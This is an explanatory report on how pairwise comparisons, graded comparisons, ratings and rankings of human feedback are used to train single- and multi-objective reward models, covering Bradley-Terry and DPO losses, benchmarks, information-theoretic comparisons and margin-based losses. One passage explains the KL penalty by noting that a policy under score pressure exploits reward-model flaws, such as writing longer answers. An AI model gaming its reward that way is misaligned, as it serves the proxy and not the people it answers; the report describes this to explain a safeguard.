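# Ordinal and pairwise human feedback in multi-objective reward modelling for language models

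## What are comparisons, ratings and multi-objective reward models?

In reward modelling, developers collect human judgements of a language model's responses, fit a second model (the reward model) to those judgements, and use its scores to train the language model. Most of the judgements are pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A comparison records which response is better but not by how much. This causes little trouble when one response only has to be better overall, but more when the model must trade off objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

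Suppose a user asks how to remove a wasp nest from an attic. Response A explains how to spray the nest at dusk and cut it down, and leaves out the danger of stings and falls. Response B describes the dangers and recommends a pest controller, but hardly explains the removal. An annotator could judge the pair in four ways:

- a pairwise comparison: A is better;
- a graded comparison: A is slightly better;
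- ratings: 4 out of 5 for A, 3 out of 5 for B;
- one comparison per objective: A is better on helpfulness, B on harmlessness.

Comparisons, graded comparisons and rankings are all ordinal feedback. In a graded comparison, "much better" ranks above "slightly better", but the scale doesn't specify by how much. Some annotators rank four or more responses at once, as *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes, and developers then split the ranking into pairs. Ratings look cardinal, meaning that a gain of 2 is worth twice a gain of 1. Developers often train reward models on this assumption, whether or not annotators use the scale that way.

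Only the per-objective comparisons show that A is better on some objectives and B on others. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) describes how an annotator making an overall choice weighs helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, and the reward model receives a single signal with no breakdown by objective.

Comparisons became the usual format because early researchers on learning from human preferences held that people compare more consistently than they score. Two annotators may disagree about whether a response deserves a 3 or a 4 and still agree that it is better than another. Oprea and Bâra trace the format to robotics and sequential decision-making, where researchers used it to train agents for goals that people find easier to judge by comparison than to specify. It then spread to text summarisation, and InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following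 model of 2022, made it standard for chat assistants. Annotators still disagree about some comparisons, which is why Lambert and colleagues put the highest attainable accuracy on older comparison test sets at 60 to 70%.

### From judgements to a trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and then train the language model, called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The last stage typically uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy usually starts from a model that already answers prompts fluently after supervised fine-tuning on example responses (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*).

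A reward model is commonly a copy of a language model whose final layer, which normally predicts the next word, gives way to a linear layer with one output. To fit that output to comparisons, developers need an assumption that links scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, from a statistics paper of 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

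Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $\succ$ means "wins against", $r(x,y)$ is the hidden score of a response, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of winning. A response that scores 1 higher than the other has about a 73% chance of winning, and one that scores 2 higher has about an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the difference between them.

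Training looks for scores under which the observed choices are as probable as possible. In practice it minimises the negative log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, $D$ for the dataset, $y_w$ for the response the annotator chose, $y_l$ for the one the annotator rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the dataset. If the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one, the pair contributes a loss of about 0.31. If it scores the rejected response 1 point higher, the loss is about 1.31. The loss doesn't depend on how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response, though variants can use labels for preference strength.

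Ratings need no second response. The reward model predicts the number directly, and training minimises the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SE}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y,\,s)\sim D}\Big[\big\lVert r_\theta(x,y) - s \big\rVert^2\Big]$$

In this formula, $s$ is the rating that response $y$ received. If annotators rated the response on $K$ objectives, $s$ and $r_\theta(x,y)$ are both lists of $K$ numbers, and the double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared differences between them. The loss is the same for predicting a 3 when the annotator gave a 4 as for predicting a 1 when the annotator gave a 2, so it assumes that the steps between adjacent ratings are equal.

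Once the reward model exists, training the policy for reward alone would be risky. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people, and a policy under pressure to raise its score finds the flaws, for instance by writing longer answers because the reward model favours length. Developers therefore charge the policy for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model it started as. The charge is the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

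$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \,\right]$$

The policy $\pi$ gives response $y$ the probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, the reference model gives it $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the reference model. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence. The size of the rewards matters here as well as their order, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$. Best-of-N sampling is a simpler use of a reward model. The language model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score, so only the order of the rewards matters.

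Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It starts from a mathematical fact about the objective above: for any reward $r$, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides by a constant $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Solving that relation for the reward gives the form that Lambert and colleagues use to evaluate DPO models:

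$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Every policy thus implies a reward. Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss, and the term with $Z(x)$ cancels, since both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is a loss in the policy's own probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

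The parameters $\theta$ are now those of the policy. Training raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones, each relative to the reference model. Like the two-step method, DPO assumes the Bradley-Terry model, and it retains the KL penalty through $\beta$.

### Two meanings of "scalar"

A scalar is a single number, and writers on reward models use the word for two different things. "Scalar feedback" usually means a rating. A "scalar reward model" is a model that outputs one number per response, and most scalar reward models learned from comparisons, without any annotator ever giving a number. The kind of feedback and the kind of output are separate choices, which makes four combinations:

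| Feedback | One number per response | One number per objective |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | InstructGPT's reward model | Llama 2's reward models |
| Ratings | Models trained on UltraFeedback's overall score | ArmoRM |

The examples in the right-hand column come from Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They cite Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, both as a system with Bradley-Terry reward models and as one with multi-objective reward models. The simplest way to combine the two approaches is to fit one Bradley-Terry model per objective, on comparisons that annotators made for that objective. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained their own model, ArmoRM, to predict ratings from eight datasets on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, by minimising the squared error.

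UltraFeedback, a public dataset, rates responses on a five-point scale for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and overall quality. A developer could fit one model output to the overall score by squared error. More often, developers first turn the ratings into comparisons, labelling as chosen the response with the higher overall score or the higher average on the other four objectives. Wang, Xiong and colleagues object that a pair rated 1 and 5 then gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. The table lists models trained on these comparisons under ratings because the annotators supplied ratings, although the loss depends only on which response was rated higher.

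A reward model's architecture does little to determine whether it is trained on ratings or comparisons, or whether it has one output or several. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) trained the same design twice, once on ratings with 19 outputs and once on 273,000 comparisons with one output. The design generates rewards by removing noise step by step, so it needs target values to learn from. The ratings supplied these values, but for the comparisons the researchers had to invent them. They placed the targets for the chosen and rejected responses symmetrically around zero, always one point apart, and added a Bradley-Terry loss to enforce the order.

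### Reward vectors, weighted sums and the Pareto front

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, define a multi-objective reward model as a function that gives each prompt and response a list of $K$ numbers, one for each objective. That list is the reward vector. To pick a response, or to train a policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, developers must reduce the vector to a single number. This step is scalarisation, and a weighted sum is its commonest form:

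$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

The score on objective $i$ is $r_i$, and the weight $w_i$ expresses how much that objective counts. Add to the wasp example a response C, which tells the user to leave the nest alone until winter, and give all three responses made-up scores out of ten:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum with weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
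|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

B beats C on both objectives, so C is not the best choice under any sensible weighting. Neither A nor B is better on both objectives, so the choice between them depends on the weights. If the weights add up to 1, A ranks above B when helpfulness has a weight above 0.6. A and B form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse.

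A weighted sum cannot always select every point on the front. If C had scored 6.5 on helpfulness and 4.5 on harmlessness, it would have been on the front, as a compromise that neither A nor B beats on both scores. But whatever the weights, A or B would have a higher sum, so C would never be selected.

A weighted sum depends on how large the scores are, not just on which response scores higher. Doubling all three harmlessness scores leaves every comparison on either objective the same. But with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, B now has 8.3 points against 7.5 for A, which reverses the choice.

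The weights can vary by prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues argue that safety should weigh heavily when a prompt could draw out a dangerous answer and lightly when a user wants help with mathematics. ArmoRM therefore adds a small gating network that reads the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. Most of the objectives reward length, so before summing the scores, the researchers subtract from each one a multiple of the verbosity score large enough to remove the correlation between the two. They then fit the gating network with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten comparison datasets while the rest of the model stays fixed. ArmoRM thus learns its scores from ratings and its weights from comparisons, and it too returns a single number, the weighted sum.

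### What the benchmarks measure

Much of the evidence on reward models comes from benchmarks, most of which consist of comparisons. Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench from 2,985 prompts on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected response that people had verified. RewardBench measures accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher, so random guessing would average 50%.

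RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect small errors regardless of style. The rejected response in each pair contains a subtle mistake, and every response comes in concise, detailed and formatted versions. Liu and colleagues found that on the hard pairs, where the wrong response has the more attractive style, even Skywork-Reward, a leading model of 2024, preferred the correct response only 46.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

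RewardBench has since become much less useful for distinguishing between good models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that scores typically exceed 90 and that a higher score does not reliably lead to a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported a negative correlation, among top models, between RewardBench scores and results after RLHF. That paper introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a larger benchmark of 18,593 prompts, and checked it against actual RLHF runs.

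*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the direct successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and most of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users. In five of the domains, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. Existing models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. By September 2026, Wang, He and colleagues were testing on RewardBench 2, PPE, RM-Bench, RMB and JudgeBench, but not on the original RewardBench. Of these, RMB is the most relevant to multi-objective reward modelling because it reports helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Newer benchmarks test whether reward models can follow differing preferences. In *RMGAP* (2026), the correct response is the one that fits a preference expressed in the prompt, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests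 preferences that vary from user to user.

Accuracy measures only whether a reward model puts responses in the right order. A model can rank every pair correctly and still have badly proportioned gaps between its scores, and a weighted sum depends on those gaps. Ties, the sixth domain of RewardBench 2, is a partial exception. Its questions have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and part of the score depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

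A reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts its usefulness better for best-of-N sampling than for PPO training. Malik and colleagues ran best-of-N sampling with 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and performance on other tasks. In 17 PPO runs, low-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest scorers did worse than that because they derived from a different base model than the policy. The researchers advise developers to apply the recipe of a top reward model to their own base model.

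## How much does one comparison tell compared with one rating?

The "information" in a judgement can mean its capacity, which depends on how many different answers the format allows, or how precisely an answer measures the difference in quality between two responses. A five-point rating has more capacity than a pairwise comparison because it can take five values rather than two. But it may not be more precise, since annotators make errors in both formats and a scale with more steps gives them more opportunities to do so.

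### Capacity in bits

Capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers:

| Judgement | Possible answers | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One pairwise comparison | 2 | 1 |
| One five-point rating | 5 | 2.32 |
| One graded comparison with seven levels | 7 | 2.81 |
| One ranking of four responses | 24 | 4.58 |
| Two five-point ratings | 25 | 4.64 |

One comparison is fairly matched against two ratings, since a rating of one response gives no information about the other. By this count, two ratings hold more than four times as much information as one comparison. A ranking of four responses holds almost as much as two ratings, or almost half as much as ratings of all four.

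One bit per comparison and 2.32 bits per five-point rating are upper limits. An annotator who tossed a coin for every pair would use the full bit but reveal nothing about the responses. An annotator who gave almost every response a 4 would use very little of the 2.32 bits. A comparison also carries less information when its outcome is predictable, at most 0.29 bits on average if one response wins 95% of the time.

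### Information about the difference in quality

Fisher information measures how precisely data can locate an unknown quantity. It adds up across independent judgements, and one divided by the total is the lowest variance that an unbiased estimate can have. Here the unknown quantity is the difference between the hidden scores of two responses, $\Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$. Under the Bradley-Terry model the first response wins with probability $p = \sigma(\Delta)$. Let $z$ be 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The log-likelihood of the answer and its slope are

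$$\ell(\Delta) = z\log p + (1-z)\log(1-p), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{d\Delta} = z - p,$$

because the slope of $p$ itself is $p(1-p)$. Fisher information is the average square of the slope of the log-likelihood, which in this case is the variance of $z$:

$$I_{\text{comparison}} = p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

One comparison provides the most Fisher information, 1/4, when the two responses are equally good. A hundred independent comparisons of two such responses provide a total of 25, so the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.2.

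For the ratings, suppose each one equals the hidden score plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and variance $s^2$. (The letter $s$ now stands for the size of the error, not for the rating.) The difference between two ratings then has variance $2s^2$, which gives

$$I_{\text{two ratings}} = \frac{1}{2s^2}$$

Setting the two expressions equal gives a noise level of $s = 1/\sqrt{2p(1-p)}$, at which one comparison is as informative as two ratings. This break-even point and the figures derived from it are this report's own calculations.

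| True difference | Chance that the better response wins | Information from one comparison | Break-even noise $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.18 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 3.33 |

If the ratings are less noisy than the break-even level, two ratings give more information than one comparison. With $s = 1$, two ratings give as much information as two comparisons when the responses are equally good, and as much as 11 comparisons when the true difference is 3. The number rises because almost everyone picks the better response whether it is better by 3 or by 4, so their choices hardly distinguish the two cases. Comparisons are most useful for close pairs, where annotators also disagree most.

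The noise is measured in Bradley-Terry units, which have no fixed relation to points on a rating scale. If a response rated one point higher wins 73% of direct comparisons, one point equals one unit, and the break-even noise for equal responses is 1.41 points. If it wins 88%, one point equals two units, and the break-even noise is 0.71 points.

The Bradley-Terry model can also be read as a psychological model in which an annotator forms a noisy impression of each response and picks the one with the better impression. The noise in each impression has a standard deviation of about 1.28. If putting a number on an impression increases that standard deviation by even 10%, comparing two equally good responses gives as much information as rating both. Keeping only the order therefore loses little information when two responses are close in quality.

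### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that annotators choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) proves that, if they do, training on enough comparisons recovers the hidden scores up to an added constant. It also shows that a wrong assumption about how annotators choose can lead to badly tuned policies. For finding only the order, *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2018) proves, without assuming Bradley-Terry, that ranking items by the number of comparisons they won is as accurate as any method can be, up to a constant factor.

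The calculation for ratings assumes that all annotators share one scale, but some are lenient and some strict. A constant leniency cancels out of the difference only if the same person rates both responses. Suppose $s = 1$ and the annotators' leniency also varies with a standard deviation of 1. The information from two ratings by different people then falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the same as from one comparison of equal responses. An annotator who uses only 3s and 4s where others use the whole scale distorts the difference even when rating both responses. A five-point scale is also bounded, so two excellent responses may both get a 5 although one is better.

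### Measuring the noise in practice

Whether comparing or rating is noisier has to be measured. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) still describes comparing as popular partly because it is assumed to be easier. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested which was noisier in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each experiment randomly assigned 100 workers to answer the same questions either by rating or by comparing. Workers judged, for example, the areas of 25 circles, the ages of people in ten photographs or the distances between 16 pairs of American cities.

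The researchers then turned the ratings into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error. Five tasks had correct answers. For the other two, rating advertising taglines and judging the relevance of image-search results, "error" meant the share of answers on which workers disagreed with each other. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, published a second version of the results with several different figures:

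| Task | Direct comparison, 2014 | Converted ratings, 2014 | Direct comparison, 2015 | Converted ratings, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 17% | 20% |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 20% | 29% |
| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 44% | 42% |
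| Relevance of images | 22% | 27% | 31% | 35% |

Direct comparisons had fewer errors than comparisons derived from ratings on all seven tasks in 2014 and on six in 2015. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two items by scoring each one and then checking which score is higher. If they did, ratings would be at least as good as comparisons, because anyone can turn two ratings into a comparison and processing data never adds information. Comparisons derived from ratings can therefore be noisier than those workers make directly. This matters for datasets such as UltraFeedback, where developers derive comparisons from ratings.

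The comparison version was also faster on every task. In the 2015 figures, the median worker finished it in 44 to 73% of the time the rating version took. But it showed the questions two at a time, so those workers probably gave about half as many answers. Comparing items saved time over the whole set, although one comparison may take as long as one rating or longer.

The results transfer only partly to language models. Most of the tasks had a factual numerical answer, and workers could judge a circle or a photograph at a glance. The tagline task, in which workers considered originality, clarity and relevance together, was the closest to judging chatbot responses. It was also the only task where the advantage of comparing disappeared in the 2015 figures. With about 50 workers in each group, a two-point gap in either direction is weak evidence.

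### From single answers to estimated scores

Fewer errors per answer do not guarantee better estimates, because each comparison has less capacity. Shah and colleagues therefore also asked how accurately $n$ judgements can reveal the qualities of $d$ items. They used the minimax error, which is the average squared error of the best possible method in the least favourable case. For comparisons they assumed the Thurstone model, which resembles Bradley-Terry but has normally distributed noise. With judgements spread evenly over items or pairs, and with $n$ large enough, the error per item is

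$$\text{ratings: } \frac{\sigma_c^2\, d}{n}, \qquad \text{comparisons: between } 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{\sigma_o^2\, d}{n} \text{ and } \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{\sigma_o^2\, d}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_c$ is the noise in a rating, $\sigma_o$ is the noise in a comparison, and $\kappa$ is at most 1/4 and shrinks as the range of qualities grows relative to $\sigma_o$. Both errors depend on $d$ and $n$ in the same way. Doubling the number of judgements halves each error, so collecting more judgements does not by itself favour ratings or comparisons. The choice depends on the noise and on how widely the items differ in quality.

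The theorem doesn't determine how noisy ratings must be before comparisons do better. Even when $\kappa$ is at its maximum, the upper bound is 400,000 times the lower one. Comparisons are certain to do better only if ratings are about nine times as noisy, and ratings are certain to do better only if their noise is below about 1.4% of the noise in comparisons. Almost all realistic cases fall between these two thresholds. Lee and Courtade later improved the lower bounds in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*. Shah and colleagues advise practitioners to collect a small sample in both formats on questions with known answers and measure the noise directly, which is hard to do for open-ended chat responses.

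They also estimated scores from their own data. For three tasks they repeatedly drew five workers from each group and compared the estimates with the truth:

| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, ratings | Rank correlation, comparisons | Rank correlation, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distance between cities | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
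| Pitch of piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

The rank correlation is Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one. Comparisons recovered the order better than ratings on all three tasks. They recovered the sizes better on two, and the formats were about equal on the spelling task. The large gap for city distances may be unreliable, because two of the reported figures are hard to reconcile. A tau of 0.085 means that about 46% of pairs are in the wrong order, which matches the 46% error rate for converted ratings in the 2014 paper. The 2015 paper lowered that rate to 20% but kept the same tau.

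### Which pairs to compare

A rating of one item is useful whatever else annotators rate, but the value of a comparison depends on which other pairs they compare. Shah and colleagues describe this with a graph in which every item is a point and every compared pair is a line. If the graph has separate pieces, repeating the same comparisons can't show how the items in one piece score against those in another.

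Among connected graphs, some work much better than others. Take ten responses of about equal quality and a budget of 900 comparisons. If annotators compare only neighbours in a chain (first with second, second with third, and so on), each pair gets 100 comparisons. The difference between the first response and the last is the sum of nine estimated steps, and its standard error is 0.6. Comparing one fixed response with each of the other nine lowers the standard error between any two of those nine to 0.28. Spreading the budget over all 45 pairs lowers it to 0.2. (These are original calculations from the Fisher information above.)

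Shah and colleagues prove that, for $d$ items and $n$ comparisons, the total squared error grows in proportion to $d^2/n$ when the comparisons cover all pairs or link every item to one central item. The error grows at least as fast as $d^3/n$ when the comparisons form a chain, a ring, or two groups joined by a single pair. They also tested five arrangements on tasks involving circles, ages and distances, with 140 workers per task. Comparing all pairs generally gave the lowest error and the chain the highest.

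Annotators compare responses to the same prompt and rarely across prompts, so the graph of compared responses splits into many disconnected pieces. The reward model links these pieces only through its shared parameters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that comparisons within prompts do not determine how much one prompt matters relative to another.

### Rankings of several responses

Ranking collects many connected pairs at once. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that rankings carry more information than pairs but demand more of annotators. Shah and colleagues cite a recommendation from psychology to show people no more than seven options.

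The standard model for rankings is the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of all $K$ responses, then the best of those that remain, and continues until one is left. If $y_1$ is the response in first place and $y_K$ the one in last place, the probability of the ranking is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

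For three responses with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first ranks first with probability 0.67, and the second then beats the third with probability 0.73. The ranking in order of score therefore has probability 0.49. With two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Developers can fit a reward model to rankings by maximising this probability, or they can split each ranking into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to each, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analysed both methods. They assumed that annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, as if training adjusted only the reward model's last layer. Under these assumptions, both methods converge to the true reward, to the extent that the compared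 responses reveal it. With enough data, fitting whole rankings gives estimates that vary less than those from pairs. The proofs don't establish this advantage for limited data. The error bound for whole rankings grows faster with $K$ than the bound for pairs, although the researchers think this is because their proof is loose.

Splitting a ranking into pairs works because, under the Plackett-Luce model, any two responses in the ranking follow the Bradley-Terry model regardless of what else is on the list. But the pairs are not independent evidence. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, it follows that A ranks above C. Six separate comparisons of four responses could come out in 64 ways, some of them circular, while a ranking allows only 24. An annotator who misreads one of the four responses may also get all three pairs that include it wrong.

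The Fisher information shows how much this matters. For $K$ equally good responses, an original calculation finds that one ranking is worth

$$2\left(K - 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{3} - \dots - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)$$

independent comparisons spread evenly over the pairs. That is 3.8 comparisons for a ranking of four, which splits into six pairs, and 8.8 for a ranking of seven, which splits into 21. Splitting hardly harms the estimates themselves: compared with fitting whole rankings, it raises their variance by about 6% for four responses and 12% for seven. The danger is overconfidence. A developer who counts the six pairs from each ranking of four as independent would report standard errors that are too small by a factor of about 1.3. For rankings of seven, the factor is about 1.6.

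Splitting rankings into pairs can also bias the scores if developers keep the wrong pairs. Khetan (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, warns that naive splitting can fail to converge to the right answer because it ignores the dependence between pairs, and proposes weighting the pairs unequally. This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues, who use complete rankings and keep every pair. Suppose instead that a developer keeps only neighbouring pairs from rankings of A, B and C, where A should beat each of the others with odds of 2 to 1. In the pairs kept, A beats B with odds of only 1.67 to 1, and more data would not correct the error.

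Zhu and colleagues warn that collecting more pairs or rankings may not be enough to produce a good policy. In an example with four possible responses, always choosing the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons are collected. Rarely compared responses have uncertain scores, so the highest score may belong to a response that was overestimated by chance. The loss shrinks as data accumulate if the policy is instead based on a pessimistic estimate, the lowest reward consistent with the data. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty in RLHF as a practical substitute for the pessimistic estimate, because it keeps the policy close to responses that the data cover.

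### Counting judgements for several objectives

With several objectives, the number of judgements multiplies. Suppose developers want to know how responses to one prompt differ on five objectives, such as the four specific ones in UltraFeedback plus harmlessness:

| Format | Two responses | Four responses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of every pair | 5 | 30 |
| Comparisons of the fewest pairs that connect all responses | 5 | 15 |
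| Ratings | 10 | 20 |
| Rankings | 5 | 5 |

Comparing two responses takes half as many judgements as rating them. With four responses, rating takes fewer judgements than comparing every pair, because each rating can be used in three pairs. Rankings need the fewest answers, but each one is harder to give. The number of answers also overstates the differences in effort, because an annotator who has read two long responses can answer five questions about them without rereading them.

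These counts assume that an annotator judges each objective separately. An annotator's overall impression often affects their answers on specific objectives, which psychologists call the halo effect. In the extreme case, an annotator decides which response is better overall and repeats that choice for all five objectives, so the five comparisons carry 1 bit instead of 5. If the annotator instead gives each response one overall rating and repeats it for every objective, the ten ratings carry 4.64 bits instead of 23.2.

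A weaker halo can distort ratings without changing which response wins a comparison. In the wasp example, response A scored 9 on helpfulness and 2 on harmlessness, and response B scored 5 and 8. An annotator who cares mostly about helpfulness might form overall impressions of 6.9 for A and 5.9 for B. If each harmlessness judgement is an even mix of the true score and the overall impression, B's lead on harmlessness shrinks from 6 points to 2.5, but a comparison would still usually favour B. Once the overall impression makes up more than about 86% of each judgement, A appears better on harmlessness too. If B's true lead were only 1 point, a share of 50% would cancel it.

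When that happens, A is ahead on both objectives in the comparisons, and the trade-off is lost from the data. A reward model trained on them would prefer A under any weights, and more comparisons from the same annotators would not correct the error. Ratings can preserve some of the trade-off. With an overall share of 90%, A leads by 1.3 points on helpfulness but by only 0.3 on harmlessness, although rounding to whole points could remove this difference. Developers can look for a halo by checking how often an annotator prefers one response on one objective and the other response on another. They can also give each objective to a different annotator, so that one person's impression doesn't affect all five answers. If they collect ratings this way, however, each objective may be on a different scale, which distorts any weighted sum.

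## How is the strength of a preference used in training?

The plain Bradley-Terry loss uses only the direction of a graded comparison, not its strength. For example, an annotator may judge a working program much better than a broken one, and one working program slightly better than another because its comments are clearer. If developers store both judgements as wins, the loss treats the two pairs alike. The reward model may still learn a wider gap for the first pair if annotators sometimes disagree about pairs like the second. If they always agree, the stored data don't distinguish a large improvement from a small one, and a weighted sum of several objectives depends on that difference.

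### Margins, weights and soft labels

The simplest remedies insert a number for preference strength into the Bradley-Terry loss. Let $\Delta$ now stand for the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three such losses:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{margin:}\quad & -\log\sigma(\Delta - m)\\
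\text{scaled:}\quad & -c\,\log\sigma(\Delta)\\
\text{soft label:}\quad & -p\,\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)
\end{aligned}$$

Meta's researchers used the margin $m$ for Llama 2. Their annotators chose from "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better", and in one setting these labels had margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The team behind HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, proposed the scaled loss, with weights $c$ of 3, 2 and 1. Apple's researchers used soft labels, which replace a win probability of 1 with a lower probability $p$, for example 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65.

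For a pair with a score gap of 1, the losses come out as follows:

| Loss | Label | Setting | Value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | any | none | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Margin | significantly better | $m=3$ | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| Margin | slightly better | $m=1$ | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Scaled | significantly better | $c=3$ | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Scaled | slightly better | $c=1$ | 0.31 | 0.27 |
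| Soft label | significantly better | $p=0.95$ | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Soft label | slightly better | $p=0.75$ | 0.56 | 0.02 |

The gradient is the rate at which the loss falls as the gap widens, which is how strongly a pair pushes the two scores apart. The margin and the weight strengthen this push for strong preferences, while soft labels weaken it for weak ones. With $p=0.75$, the push disappears at a gap of 1.10, and beyond that the loss pulls the scores back together. The margin and scaled losses never do this, so even a "slightly better" pair with a gap of 10 still pushes the scores slightly further apart.

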